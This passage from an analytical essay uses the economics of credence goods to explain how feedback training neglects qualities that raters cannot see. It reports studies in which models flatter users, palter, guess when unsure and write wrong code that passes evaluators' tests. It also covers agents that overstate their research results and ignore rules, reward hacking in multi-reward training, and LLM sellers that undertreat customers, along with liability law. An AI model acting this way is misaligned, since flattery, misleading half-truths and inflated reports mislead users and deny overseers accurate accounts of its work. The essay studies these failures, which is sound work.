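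Training also made four vaguer faults more common. The largest increase was in paltering, which means using true statements to mislead, as when an adviser praises a fund's past returns and doesn't mention its risks. Paltering also became more harmful, with the loss associated with it nearly doubling in a statistical model of how well customers' purchases turned out. Of the faults measured, paltering is the most like the missing exercises in the advice about a sore knee, because the fault lies in what the answer omits.

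The results for paltering deserve less confidence than those for the product features. A language model did the classifying, and the people Liang and colleagues asked to do the same task agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance. The increases were also much smaller outside the shopping setting, at 8 to 10 percentage points across 100 other assistant roles and 4 to 10 points on political questions.

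How far the findings apply to commercial chatbots depends mainly on what the models are rewarded for. The models in the study were small, and their training rewarded only the customer's satisfaction at the end of the conversation. Commercial developers combine this kind of signal with others, including checks of whether answers are correct.

Liang and colleagues also found that a model can respond to a seller's interests without further training. When they told commercial models to serve both the user and an institution with its own goals, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each made unverified claims about 26 percentage points more often. A language model has no income, but a company that deploys one can instruct it to serve the company's interests.

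### Agreeing with the user

AI researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training increases it. Like Gans, they treat training as a reweighting of the answers a model could already give. It multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\beta r}$, where *r* is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of training. Let *p* be the share of answers that agree with the user before training. If $m_1$ is the average multiplier for agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average for correcting ones, then

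$$\text{share that agree after training} = \frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

The share rises whenever $m_1$ is larger than $m_0$, but how much it rises depends on where it starts:

| Answers that agree before training | Multiplier for agreeing, relative to correcting | Answers that agree after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 67 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 2 | 33 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 2 | 2 per cent |
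| 20 per cent | 0.5 | 11 per cent |

In the third row, the reward favours flattery as strongly as in the first, but there is hardly any flattery to amplify. A model that almost never agrees with a false belief before feedback training is therefore fairly safe from this amplification.

Training can make a model agree with mistaken users more often even when raters dislike obvious flattery. Suppose a model has ten ways of agreeing with a mistaken user and one way of correcting him, and that before training it agrees half the time. Nine of the agreeing answers are subtle, and 55 per cent of raters prefer each of them to the correction. The tenth is so plainly wrong that only 5 per cent prefer it. Its low reward pulls the average reward for agreeing below the reward for correcting, so very light training reduces agreement slightly. Stronger training eliminates the blatant answer and keeps making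 the other nine more likely. With $\beta$ at 5, agreement reaches about 71 per cent. A developer who tested only the first stage of training would wrongly expect agreement to keep falling.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and either added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer or had the user challenge the model's first reply. For each question, they collected 64 answers that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average than the corrections.

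They then had a model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the large minority of questions where the reward favoured agreement, and reduced it on the rest. This fits the reweighting account much better than a general rule that training makes models flatter people. Even so, the model was more sycophantic overall after full feedback training than before it.

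Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias will be strongest when the person who asks the question also rates the answer. Such a rater may share the mistake and so prefer the answer that repeats it. A well-documented failure at OpenAI fits this conjecture.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after finishing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention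 to short-term feedback.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, and it went with the users' verdict.

This is the best evidence that the problem can occur in a major product, though OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. It is weaker evidence that flattery stays hidden, because by the Sunday after the release, two days of monitoring, including user feedback, had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. Flattery that may please an individual reader is easy to recognise as a pattern across thousands of answers.

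### Guessing when unsure

Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

Kalai and colleagues argue that language models guess when they are unsure because of how researchers grade them. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Even a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point, so guessing scores higher on average than saying "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, which uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, gave some credit, but an admission of uncertainty might still score lower than a plausible answer with false details.

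The figures that OpenAI published alongside the paper, in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), show how much such grading can conceal. They compare two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Wrong | 75 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Declined to answer | 1 per cent | 52 per cent |

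The older o4-mini is better than the newer model if only accuracy counts. Out of every 100 questions, it attempted 51 more than the newer model, getting 2 more right and 49 more wrong. With a penalty of even a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer, the newer model would score higher.

The comparison is evidence of both neglect and recovery. The older model hardly ever admitted ignorance, as the grading would encourage, but the newer one did so for half of the questions and lost very little accuracy. Because these are different models, the figures can't show which change in training made the difference. Progress also hasn't been steady. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* had reported that the company's first reasoning models declined to answer more often than the models they were compared with, a tendency that o4-mini seems to have lost.

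Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning. Before it, answers to which the model gave a 70 per cent probability were correct about 70 per cent of the time, and other levels of confidence were similarly reliable. Afterwards the match was noticeably worse, so the training had damaged a good measure of uncertainty that the model already had.

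Most of these tests are used to compare finished models, not to train them, and OpenAI itself says that the tests don't directly cause false statements. Their grading matters if developers choose training methods that raise test scores, or use the same sort of grading as a reward. Kalai and colleagues give good reasons to expect this, but they didn't train one model with a penalty for wrong answers and another without.

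Their proposed remedy is to state the penalty in the question. A test could tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. At a threshold of 90 per cent, a wrong answer would cost 9 points, so a model that is 80 per cent sure would lose a point on average by answering:

$$0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 9 = -1$$

A model that doesn't know the answer would do better to admit it. This lets the grader see whether the model is honest about its uncertainty, but only on questions with a known answer.

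### Code that passes its tests

In the programming half of their experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded a model when its program passed the two easiest of the roughly 34 tests that came with each problem. They chose this reward because people checking programs in a pilot study had usually written only two or three simple tests. Training taught the model to pass this kind of check. Its wrong programs had typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all of an evaluator's tests, usually three to five. In one example, the trained model's program passed 27 per cent of the full set of tests and fooled people, while the earlier model's program passed 58 per cent and did not.

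The wrong programs also became harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces into which programmers divide a long task. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their tests, which the model had learned to pass.

The experiment's settings may explain why the code became less readable. Chandna and colleagues point out that each program had to fit into 384 tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and that about a third of the problem descriptions were cut short. Such a limit encourages dense code, because a helper function uses up space the program needs to pass tests. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the limit made readability and correctness substitutes, and their multitask model predicts that readability will decline in that case. Without such a limit, their model gives much less reason to expect a decline, even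 if readability is not rewarded.

Security should follow a similar pattern, though this is an inference. A secure program and an insecure one that pass the same tests receive the same reward, so training will affect security only where it is connected to something the tests detect. Some careful habits, such as checking that an input has the right form, prevent ordinary crashes as well as attacks, so tests with unusual inputs would reward them. Tests would miss flaws that cause trouble only when someone deliberately exploits them, so training is most likely to leave those flaws uncorrected.

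A model that writes code with security holes might be unable to write anything safer, so the holes alone would not establish neglect. A fair comparison would give a model the same tasks before and after it was trained to pass tests, and have security specialists review the programs without knowing which version wrote them. The specialists could also ask the model to list the flaws in its own code.

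The same problem arises in judging whether the people who maintain a software project would accept an AI's work. SWE-bench, a widely used test of software repair, counts a change as successful if it passes the project's tests, but maintainers also have to work with the code afterwards. The research group Epoch AI applied a similarly demanding standard to its own office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's staff, and none did the work as well as Epoch would expect from an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, so high scores evidently don't guarantee acceptable work. The result doesn't show how much of the gap comes from qualities that training ignored and how much from tasks that are still too hard for the models.

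### Agents that overstate their work

An agent that runs experiments for several days and then reports on them is like a garage that writes its own invoice, because few readers will repeat the work to check the report.

In an October 2026 Epoch AI study, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and that the agents had never seen. Even with thousands of dollars of computing time for experiments, the agents' best efforts achieved only 15 per cent of the human technique's improvement. As the study's subtitle, "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", suggests, the agents' write-ups also made the results sound better than they were.

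Failing to invent the technique is a lack of ability. The overstatement is more plausibly neglect, since describing a result accurately is much easier than achieving it, and the agents had their own results to work from. But the agents may also have misjudged what they had found. Human researchers exaggerate too, so a model could have learned to do so from the scientific papers in its pretraining text. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing the same agent's reports from before and after feedback training.

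A related study found neglect that the theory doesn't predict. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), agents had six days to work on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. They did all the engineering without help, but made so little progress on the questions that the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. According to the team's essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the agents also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to get their work reviewed and how long the paper could be.

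Raters can easily see how long a paper is, so if training neglected only what raters can't see, agents should have kept to the length limit. They may have broken it because they lost track of their instructions over a very long task, which would be a failure of ability. Or training may rarely have included tasks that lasted for days, giving raters little or no chance to mark down this kind of lapse. In either case, neglect of hidden qualities explains only some of what agents get wrong.

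### Improvements that the theory has to explain

Feedback training has improved some hidden qualities. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which it led models to repeat fewer conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. This fits the theory, because a rater who knows that a popular belief is a myth will mark down an answer that repeats it. The prediction of neglect applies to falsehoods that raters don't recognise.

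Targeted training can also reduce faults that raters tend to like. Shapira and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which other researchers reduced sycophancy by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. OpenAI's two models had nearly equal accuracy on SimpleQA but gave wrong answers at very different rates. Both results are compatible with Wang and Huang's proof that incomplete evaluation always causes some loss, but they suggest that developers can partly control its size.

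It is less clear that hidden qualities improve just because models become more capable. The formula for sycophancy implies that a model more certain of the facts should have less flattery for training to amplify. But Shapira and colleagues also cite several studies in which larger models were more sycophantic than smaller ones. Knowing more may help a model both resist a user's mistake and work out what the user would like to hear.

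Reasoning before answering has had similarly mixed effects. Wang and Huang expected reasoning that makes an answer more coherent to make it more accurate too. Consistent with this, OpenAI reports that GPT-5 makes fewer false statements than earlier models, especially when it reasons. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, however, asking models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and misleading half-truths, by about 21 and 12 percentage points respectively for GPT-4o-mini. Those tests mostly involved advice or recommendations where the model had something to sell, whereas SimpleQA consists of factual questions whose answers are either right or wrong. Reasoning may improve factual answers but only make a sales pitch more persuasive.

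## Liability for inadequate work

A garage that must redo a failed repair for free has a reason to do enough work the first time, even if its customers know nothing about cars. If AI developers had to pay for inadequate answers, they might likewise have a reason to train for qualities that raters overlook. Dulleck and Kerschbamer's theory implies that an expert market should work well with either a liability rule or verifiability, which lets customers see what treatment they got. Five years later, they and Sutter tested this prediction.

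### A repair market in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues recruited 936 students and divided them into groups of four sellers and four customers, who traded for 16 rounds. In each round, a customer was equally likely to have a minor or a major problem and didn't know which. Sellers posted a price between 1 and 11 points for each treatment. Once a customer agreed to trade, the seller learned which problem he had, then chose a treatment and a price to charge. The minor treatment cost her 2 points and the major one 6. A customer whose problem was solved received 10 points minus the price. If the treatment failed, he received nothing and still paid. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points. Four points were worth a euro, and participants earned about €14 on average.

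The researchers switched four features on or off, which gave 16 versions of the market. The features were liability, verifiability, reputation and competition. Reputation meant that customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and competition meant that they compared the prices of all four sellers instead of facing one at random.

Without either protection, a selfish seller always provides the minor treatment and charges for the major one. The customer then has an even chance of a cure, worth 5 points on average, so he will pay at most 3 points rather than stay out. At that price the seller earns 1 point, less than the 1.6 she gets for doing nothing, so in theory there is no trade. With liability, the customer is sure of a cure and will pay 8, which leaves the seller an average profit of 4. With verifiability, she can post prices of 6 and 10 and earn 4 from either treatment,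 so she has no reason to ignore her diagnosis. Either protection should therefore lead every customer to trade and get the right treatment.

These are the results without reputation or competition. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that participants achieved.

| | Neither protection | Liability only | Verifiability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who traded | 45 per cent | 82 per cent | 50 per cent | 82 per cent |
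| Major problems undertreated | 53 per cent | Impossible | 60 per cent | Impossible |
| Minor problems overtreated | 6 per cent | 2 per cent | 5 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Minor problems overcharged | 88 per cent | 75 per cent | Impossible | Impossible |
| Efficiency | 18 per cent | 84 per cent | 16 per cent | 81 per cent |
| Customer's average earnings | 1.00 | 2.12 | 1.06 | 2.37 |

Liability worked about as well as the theory predicted, while verifiability made no significant difference to trade or efficiency. Customers not protected by liability would have earned more by staying out of the market. Some kept trading because they learned slowly. They traded again in the next round 57 per cent of the time after a successful treatment, and 32 per cent of the time after an insufficient one. Some sellers also deserved their trust, since 27 per cent gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds with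 neither liability nor verifiability in place.

### Why seeing the treatment did not help

Verifiability depends on sellers posting prices with equal margins, and only about 4 per cent of the posted price pairs had them. The most common pair was 6 for the minor treatment and 8 for the major one. If the seller is honest, these prices split the gains equally, with 3 points each on average. But her margin is 4 on the minor treatment and 2 on the major one, so she earns more by undertreating. Sellers seem to have chosen prices that looked fair over prices that would have made their honesty credible.

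With verifiability, sellers who had posted prices with equal margins still overtreated 40 per cent of minor problems. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, a seller earns 2 points from either treatment, but a customer with a minor problem keeps 6 points after the minor treatment and only 2 after the major one. A seller who dislikes earning less than her customer can therefore make their earnings equal, without reducing her own, by doing work he doesn't need.

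Liability leaves less room for this motive. A liable seller who wants more of the customer's money can overcharge him. Overtreating him as well would cost her 4 more points without taking any more from him. Most liable sellers did overcharge, but this only moved money from customer to seller, and the difference between a seller's two prices was usually small.

The experiment shows what liability does when enforcement is perfect. The software didn't let liable sellers choose an insufficient treatment, so no customer had to notice a failure, prove it or collect damages. Dulleck and colleagues acknowledge that real liability is harder to impose, because a court may be unable to tell whether a patient is still in pain, and the result may depend partly on what the patient did. The sellers in the experiment also diagnosed every problem correctly. Where diagnosis is uncertain, Dulleck and colleagues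 expect liable experts to overtreat to be safe, which may be one reason overtreatment is a bigger problem in medicine than in the experiment.

### What reputation and competition added

The efficiency of all 16 versions shows how much more liability mattered than the other features:

| | Neither reputation nor competition | Reputation | Competition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protection | 18 per cent | 27 per cent | 13 per cent | 14 per cent |
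| Verifiability only | 16 per cent | 30 per cent | 34 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Liability only | 84 per cent | 72 per cent | 92 per cent | 96 per cent |
| Liability and verifiability | 81 per cent | 71 per cent | 88 per cent | 93 per cent |

Competition lowered prices by about two points and brought in more customers, but did not make sellers more honest. When customers had no protection, competing sellers undertreated 73 per cent of major problems. When sellers were liable, competition mainly moved money to customers, whose average earnings rose from 2.12 to 4.56 points.

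In markets with no protection, reputation raised trade from 45 to 63 per cent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent, but it didn't reduce undertreatment, which was 56 per cent compared with 53 per cent without reputation. More customers therefore trusted sellers who were no more likely to cure them, and customers earned only 0.75 points on average. A customer with a minor problem can't discover that his seller undertreats, because the minor treatment cures him. People who trust a chatbot because its answers to their easy questions turned out well may be making the same mistake.

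### Language models as sellers

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* ran this market again, for a single round and with competition, and compared human sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Human customers chose among either human sellers or Claude sellers. Claude's instructions were to maximise its own earnings. Efficiency here is total income as a share of the maximum, so the figures aren't directly comparable with those from 2011.

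| Protection | Efficiency with human sellers | Efficiency with Claude as seller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61 per cent | 37 to 38 per cent |
| Verifiability | 65 per cent | 39 to 43 per cent |
| Liability | 84 per cent | 83 to 84 per cent |

Liability removed the disadvantage of dealing with a selfish model, while verifiability again made little difference for either kind of seller. When Claude also played the customers, all of them approached a seller when liability applied, and none did when it was absent.

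The ranges in the table cover three versions of the seller, which differed in the past trades Claude could consult. When Claude could consult 300 decisions by human customers and the prices they had faced, it set prices of 4 and 8 under verifiability, which have equal margins. About as many customers approached it (67 per cent) as approached human sellers. Claude then gave all of them the minor treatment, although it would have earned as much by treating them properly. This is evidence against the hope, which the theory of credence goods might encourage, that a model will do the right amount of work once its rewards no longer favour the wrong amount.

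The objective in the model's instructions mattered more than verifiability. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, ran the market for 16 rounds with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as every seller and customer. They changed the sentence that told sellers what to aim for, and compared undertreatment with the results from 2011. These figures are for markets with competition but no reputation:

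| Seller | Major problems undertreated, no protection | Major problems undertreated, verifiability |
|---|---|---|
| People in the 2011 experiment | 73 per cent | 53 per cent |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| GPT-5.1, maximise own earnings | 100 per cent | 97 per cent |
| GPT-5.1, care only about fairness | 2 per cent | Under 1 per cent |
| GPT-5.1, maximise both players' total earnings | 6 per cent | 3 per cent |

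The considerate objectives had drawbacks. Sellers aiming at fairness overtreated more often, probably to even out earnings, as some of the students had done. Without verifiability, sellers who maximised total earnings set prices so low that they lost money on average, which no company could keep up. GPT-5.1's customers did little to discipline dishonest sellers, because they looked mainly at price levels and ignored what the margins implied about the treatment they would get.

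In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, human sellers could also hand their decisions to Claude and pick its objective. Most did, and they most often chose to maximise their own earnings or total earnings. In markets without protection, showing customers the chosen objectives raised the share who approached a seller from 66 to 80 per cent, and efficiency rose from 52 to 74 per cent. The share of customers who chose a model with a self-interested objective fell from 53 to 11 per cent. These customers could rely on the researchers to report the objectives truthfully, but a company could advertise a considerate objective and train its model for another, so somebody would need to check the disclosure.

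In both experiments, the models played "Player A" in an abstract game, with instructions to find a strategy and, unless they were liable, a reminder that they had no legal duty to solve the customer's problem. Neither experiment shows that a chatbot would shortchange a patient. The models' objectives also came from instructions rather than training, so applying the result to feedback training assumes that rewards shape a model's conduct roughly as these instructions did. If they do, showing users what work a model did will help much less than rewarding the model for solving their problems. Liability can contribute only by changing what developers reward, because a model has no money to lose.

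### What European law covers

From 9 December 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires member states to treat software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The developer counts as the manufacturer and is liable for harm caused by a defect, even if it wasn't careless. The rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, once each country has written them into its own law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline.

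The directive's idea of liability is narrower than the economists' rule that the seller must solve the problem. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and its fitness for use is not the test. Advice for a sore knee that leaves out strengthening exercises is inadequate but probably safe. The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists the kinds of damage that qualify: death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data that the owner doesn't use for work. Purely financial loss does not qualify. Applied to some possible faults in AI outputs, the rules would probably work like this:

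| Fault | Likely harm | Compensation under the directive |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice about a medicine | Injury | Possible |
| Advice that leaves out a better treatment | Slower recovery | Unlikely, unless the omission made the advice unsafe |
| An agent that deletes family photographs | Loss of private data | Likely, if the owner can't recover them for free |
| Insecure code in a company's software | The company's financial losses | None |
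| A false claim that a television has 8K resolution | Money wasted | None |

Even the first row is uncertain, because the directive excludes information, such as the content of an e-book, but covers software that causes damage when it runs. A chatbot's advice is text, like the content of a book, but a running program produces it. If courts decide that the advice is information, the directive will not cover many of the hidden faults in chatbot answers.

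Where the directive does apply, several provisions make it easier to claim for hidden faults. Warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, so a notice saying that a chatbot makes mistakes would probably not be a complete defence. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour is liable for the harm this causes, so a developer gains little by arguing that nobody programmed the fault. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but they can ask a court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If proof is excessively difficult, the court may require them to show only that the product was likely to be defective, or that the defect was likely to have caused the damage. Claims expire after 10 years, or 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

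Under another provision, releasing an improved version of a model does not in itself prove that the earlier one was defective. Without this rule, a developer might hesitate to correct a model for fear of creating evidence against itself.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. In *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) describes a parliamentary debate in October 2026 about bringing it back. Socialists and Greens called for AI companies to be liable for harm as other manufacturers are, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was enough. Liability is hard to assign partly because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third sell it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir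 (2026) discusses this problem with Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament.

One Green member compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in its owner's house. Everyone notices an explosion, and the charger is the obvious cause, so the comparison suits an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers but not a flaw in a credence quality.

### Lawsuits in the United States

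Americans have begun to sue over chatbot advice without waiting for new legislation. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI in California in October 2026. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing her anti-seizure medicine and was in effect practising medicine without a licence. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a Florida pastor's claim that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism.

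In both cases the user couldn't judge the quality of the advice, but the problems of proof differ. If the chat log contains the schedule, a neurologist can say whether it was safe. The pastor has to show that better advice would have sent him to a doctor sooner and that the doctor would have prevented the embolism.

Other suits concern mental health. Tech Justice Law (2026), an organisation that represents plaintiffs, announced three negligence suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the manic thinking of a man with bipolar disorder. That suit concerns GPT-4o, the model whose flattery OpenAI had tried to correct in 2025. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports another case, in which the plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions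 about her husband and that OpenAI puts engagement ahead of safety. If a court accepted the argument about engagement, it would be judging the choice of what to reward as well as the answer that caused the harm.

State governments can sue without waiting for an injured person to come forward. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe separate but coordinated suits that eight state attorneys general announced on 14 October. Many of the accusations resemble earlier ones against Meta, which settled with states in August. A state can also examine patterns across many users, which may reveal a fault that no single user could recognise.

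The plaintiffs have yet to prove most of the allegations that matter here. The cases are also a poor guide to how often chatbots give bad advice, because people sue after a death or a serious injury and are unlikely to sue over a knee that took three months to recover instead of two.

### Warranties and insurance

A warranty could cover the financial losses that the European directive leaves out. The directive doesn't affect claims under a contract, so a company selling an AI programmer could promise to repair any security hole in the code it writes for free. Buyers could also treat such a promise as some evidence of quality, since it costs more for a company whose product writes code with more security holes.

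Sellers can also use contracts to avoid responsibility. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves clients to bear the losses from its AI agent. A warranty works only for faults that someone discovers. The seller of the insecure code pays if someone finds the vulnerability, but a promise that advice is "complete" means little to a reader who can't tell what is missing.

Insurance helps when the defendant can't afford to pay damages. A small firm that sells someone else's model under its own name can count as the manufacturer, and liability for one serious injury could bankrupt it. An insurer could pay the victim, and would have a reason to examine the model before setting a premium. But if the insurer can't measure hidden faults either, it would have to charge careful and careless firms much the same. Insurance would then compensate victims but weaken the incentive to prevent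 harm, because the insured firm would no longer bear the full cost of its mistakes.

### Faults that never reach a court

Liability changes a developer's behaviour only if somebody notices the harm, proves what caused it and collects compensation. Multiplying the chances of these steps gives the share of the harm that the developer can expect to pay for. If half of the users harmed by a certain kind of dangerous advice realise that the advice was to blame, and a fifth of those prove it and receive full compensation, the developer pays for a tenth of the harm. If only 2 per cent realise this, and a tenth of those succeed, it pays for 0.2 per cent.

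The earlier example of polish and accuracy shows what this does to training. Suppose raters give accuracy no weight, and the developer adds to the score whatever share of accuracy's value it expects to pay for in court. That share becomes the weight *w*, and ten units of effort divide as before:

| Share of the harm the developer pays for | Effort on accuracy | True value to the user |
|---|---|---|
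| None | 0 | 6.32 |
| 0.2 per cent | 0.00004 | 6.34 |
| 10 per cent | 0.1 | 6.92 |
| 100 per cent | 5 | 8.94 |

In this example, liability for a tenth of the harm recovers nearly a quarter of the lost value, because the first small amount of accuracy is worth the most. Weak liability can therefore be useful for faults that people eventually discover, but it does almost nothing about faults they never discover, which is where users need it most.

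Punitive damages, which some courts add to compensation, could make up for a low chance of being caught, as long as somebody notices the harm. To restore the full incentive in the second row, a court would have to award 500 times the harm, and it would need to know how many victims had never noticed.

Liability may also shift effort from some qualities of an answer to others, as the score does in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A developer that pays only for provable errors has a reason to prefer vague answers, because they are hard to prove wrong, and to send users to a doctor whether or not they need one. This would resemble the overtreatment that Dulleck and colleagues expect from liable doctors with uncertain diagnoses. In the PRISM ratings, people marked down refusals and disclaimers, so ordinary feedback would discourage this kind of caution.

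### From damages to rewards

A lawsuit can affect training only if the developer works out which kind of answer caused the harm, finds or writes similar questions, and has experts grade new answers to them. The developer can then add the results to the training signal or refuse to release a model that fails. This would let the developer check at the start for a quality that users discover late. A damages award alone wouldn't do this, because it compensates for the harm from one conversation without showing what the model should have done in others.

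The step is harder when the defendant didn't train the model. A firm that sells a medical assistant built on another company's model may have to pay damages, but it can usually change only the instructions and safeguards around the model. The directive allows the firm to seek money from other companies liable for the same damage, possibly including the developer. Without such a claim or a contract with the same effect, the people who choose the training rewards may never bear the loss.

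There is little direct evidence that legal risk has changed how developers train models. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o within days, and credited monitoring and user feedback. The suit that Carroll describes came more than a year later. Developers may well respond to the threat of a lawsuit long before one is filed. But they rarely publish why they change rewards, and concern for users or the company's reputation could explain the same changes.

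The European directive covers injuries but not purely financial losses, so researchers could use it to test whether liability affects training. Experts could grade successive models on medical questions, where bad advice might injure someone, and on financial questions, where it would only lose someone money. If medical answers began to improve faster than financial ones after December 2026, that would be some evidence that liability had influenced training. The evidence would be weak if developers were already working harder on medical safety, so the comparison would need several earlier models to establish the trend.

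## Checking hidden qualities during training

Damages give a developer a reason to prevent bad advice, but training changes only if somebody can recognise bad advice when the model produces it. A rater who reads an answer for a few minutes often can't. Developers have several ways of adding what reading alone would miss:

| Method | What it makes visible | Qualities it reaches | What it can still miss |
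|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check | Whether the output passes a test | Experience qualities that a program can test | Anything outside the test |
| Delayed feedback | What happened after the user acted | Experience qualities | Better options the user never tried |
| Rubric | Whether the answer has the listed features | Credence qualities that the rubric's author knew about | Anything not on the list |
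| AI critic or debate | Particular faults in the answer | Overlooked search qualities and some credence qualities | Faults the critic misses or the rater can't confirm |

### Testing the result

To check a program, the developer writes test inputs with known correct outputs, runs the model's program on them and rewards the model if the results match. A proof checker can check whether each step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language follows from the rules. Both methods immediately show the developer errors that a user would otherwise have discovered later.

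Tests check only the cases they include. The model that Wen and colleagues trained on two easy tests learned to write incorrect programs that passed an evaluator's few tests. A proof checker verifies every step of the reasoning, but a person still has to confirm that the theorem is the one they wanted to prove.

A reliable check can also lose its influence when the developer adds other rewards. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models on mathematics problems. They gave equal weight to a correct answer, the required format and an acceptable length. They then tried a method that keeps adjusting the weights in favour of whichever reward is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. These are average scores out of 100 on three sets of test problems:

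| Model | Weights | Correct answers | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| | Equal | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| | Adjusted | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | Before training | 8.5 | 19.9 | 68.5 |
| | Equal | 15.9 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| | Adjusted | 18.6 | 97.2 | 97.1 |

When correctness, brevity and formatting have equal weights, a short, well-formatted wrong answer earns two points out of three. Qwen quickly learned to produce such answers, and soon few correct ones were left to reinforce. In five training steps the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while the share of correct answers fell from 26 to 9 per cent.

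A program checked every answer, so correctness wasn't hidden, and neglect of hidden qualities can't explain the result. The result fits better with the idea that training first picks up whatever is easiest to learn. DeepSeek's accuracy improved even with equal weights, so adding rewards doesn't always harm accuracy. But a developer who looked only at the average of Qwen's three scores would have chosen equal weights (75) over adjusted ones (67) and kept the model that was worse at mathematics.

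### Rating advice after the purchase

Most advice can't be checked against a known correct answer, but its consequences may show whether it was good. *RLHS* uses simulated consequences, because waiting for real ones is slow and exposing people to bad ones may be unethical.

In its main example, a chatbot advises a customer on three products whose features the customer can't see. A second language model plays the customer and decides what to buy. It then works out the outcome, such as whether the television really has the 8K resolution the customer wanted, and compares two such episodes knowing how each turned out. The outcome depends on the product, not on what the chatbot said about it, so the chatbot can't earn a better rating by raising false hopes.

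200 people used either a chatbot trained this way or one trained on ratings given right after the conversation. They rated the advice and decided whether to buy a product. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, rated the advice again, and could return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the advice, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
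| Rating once outcomes were known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
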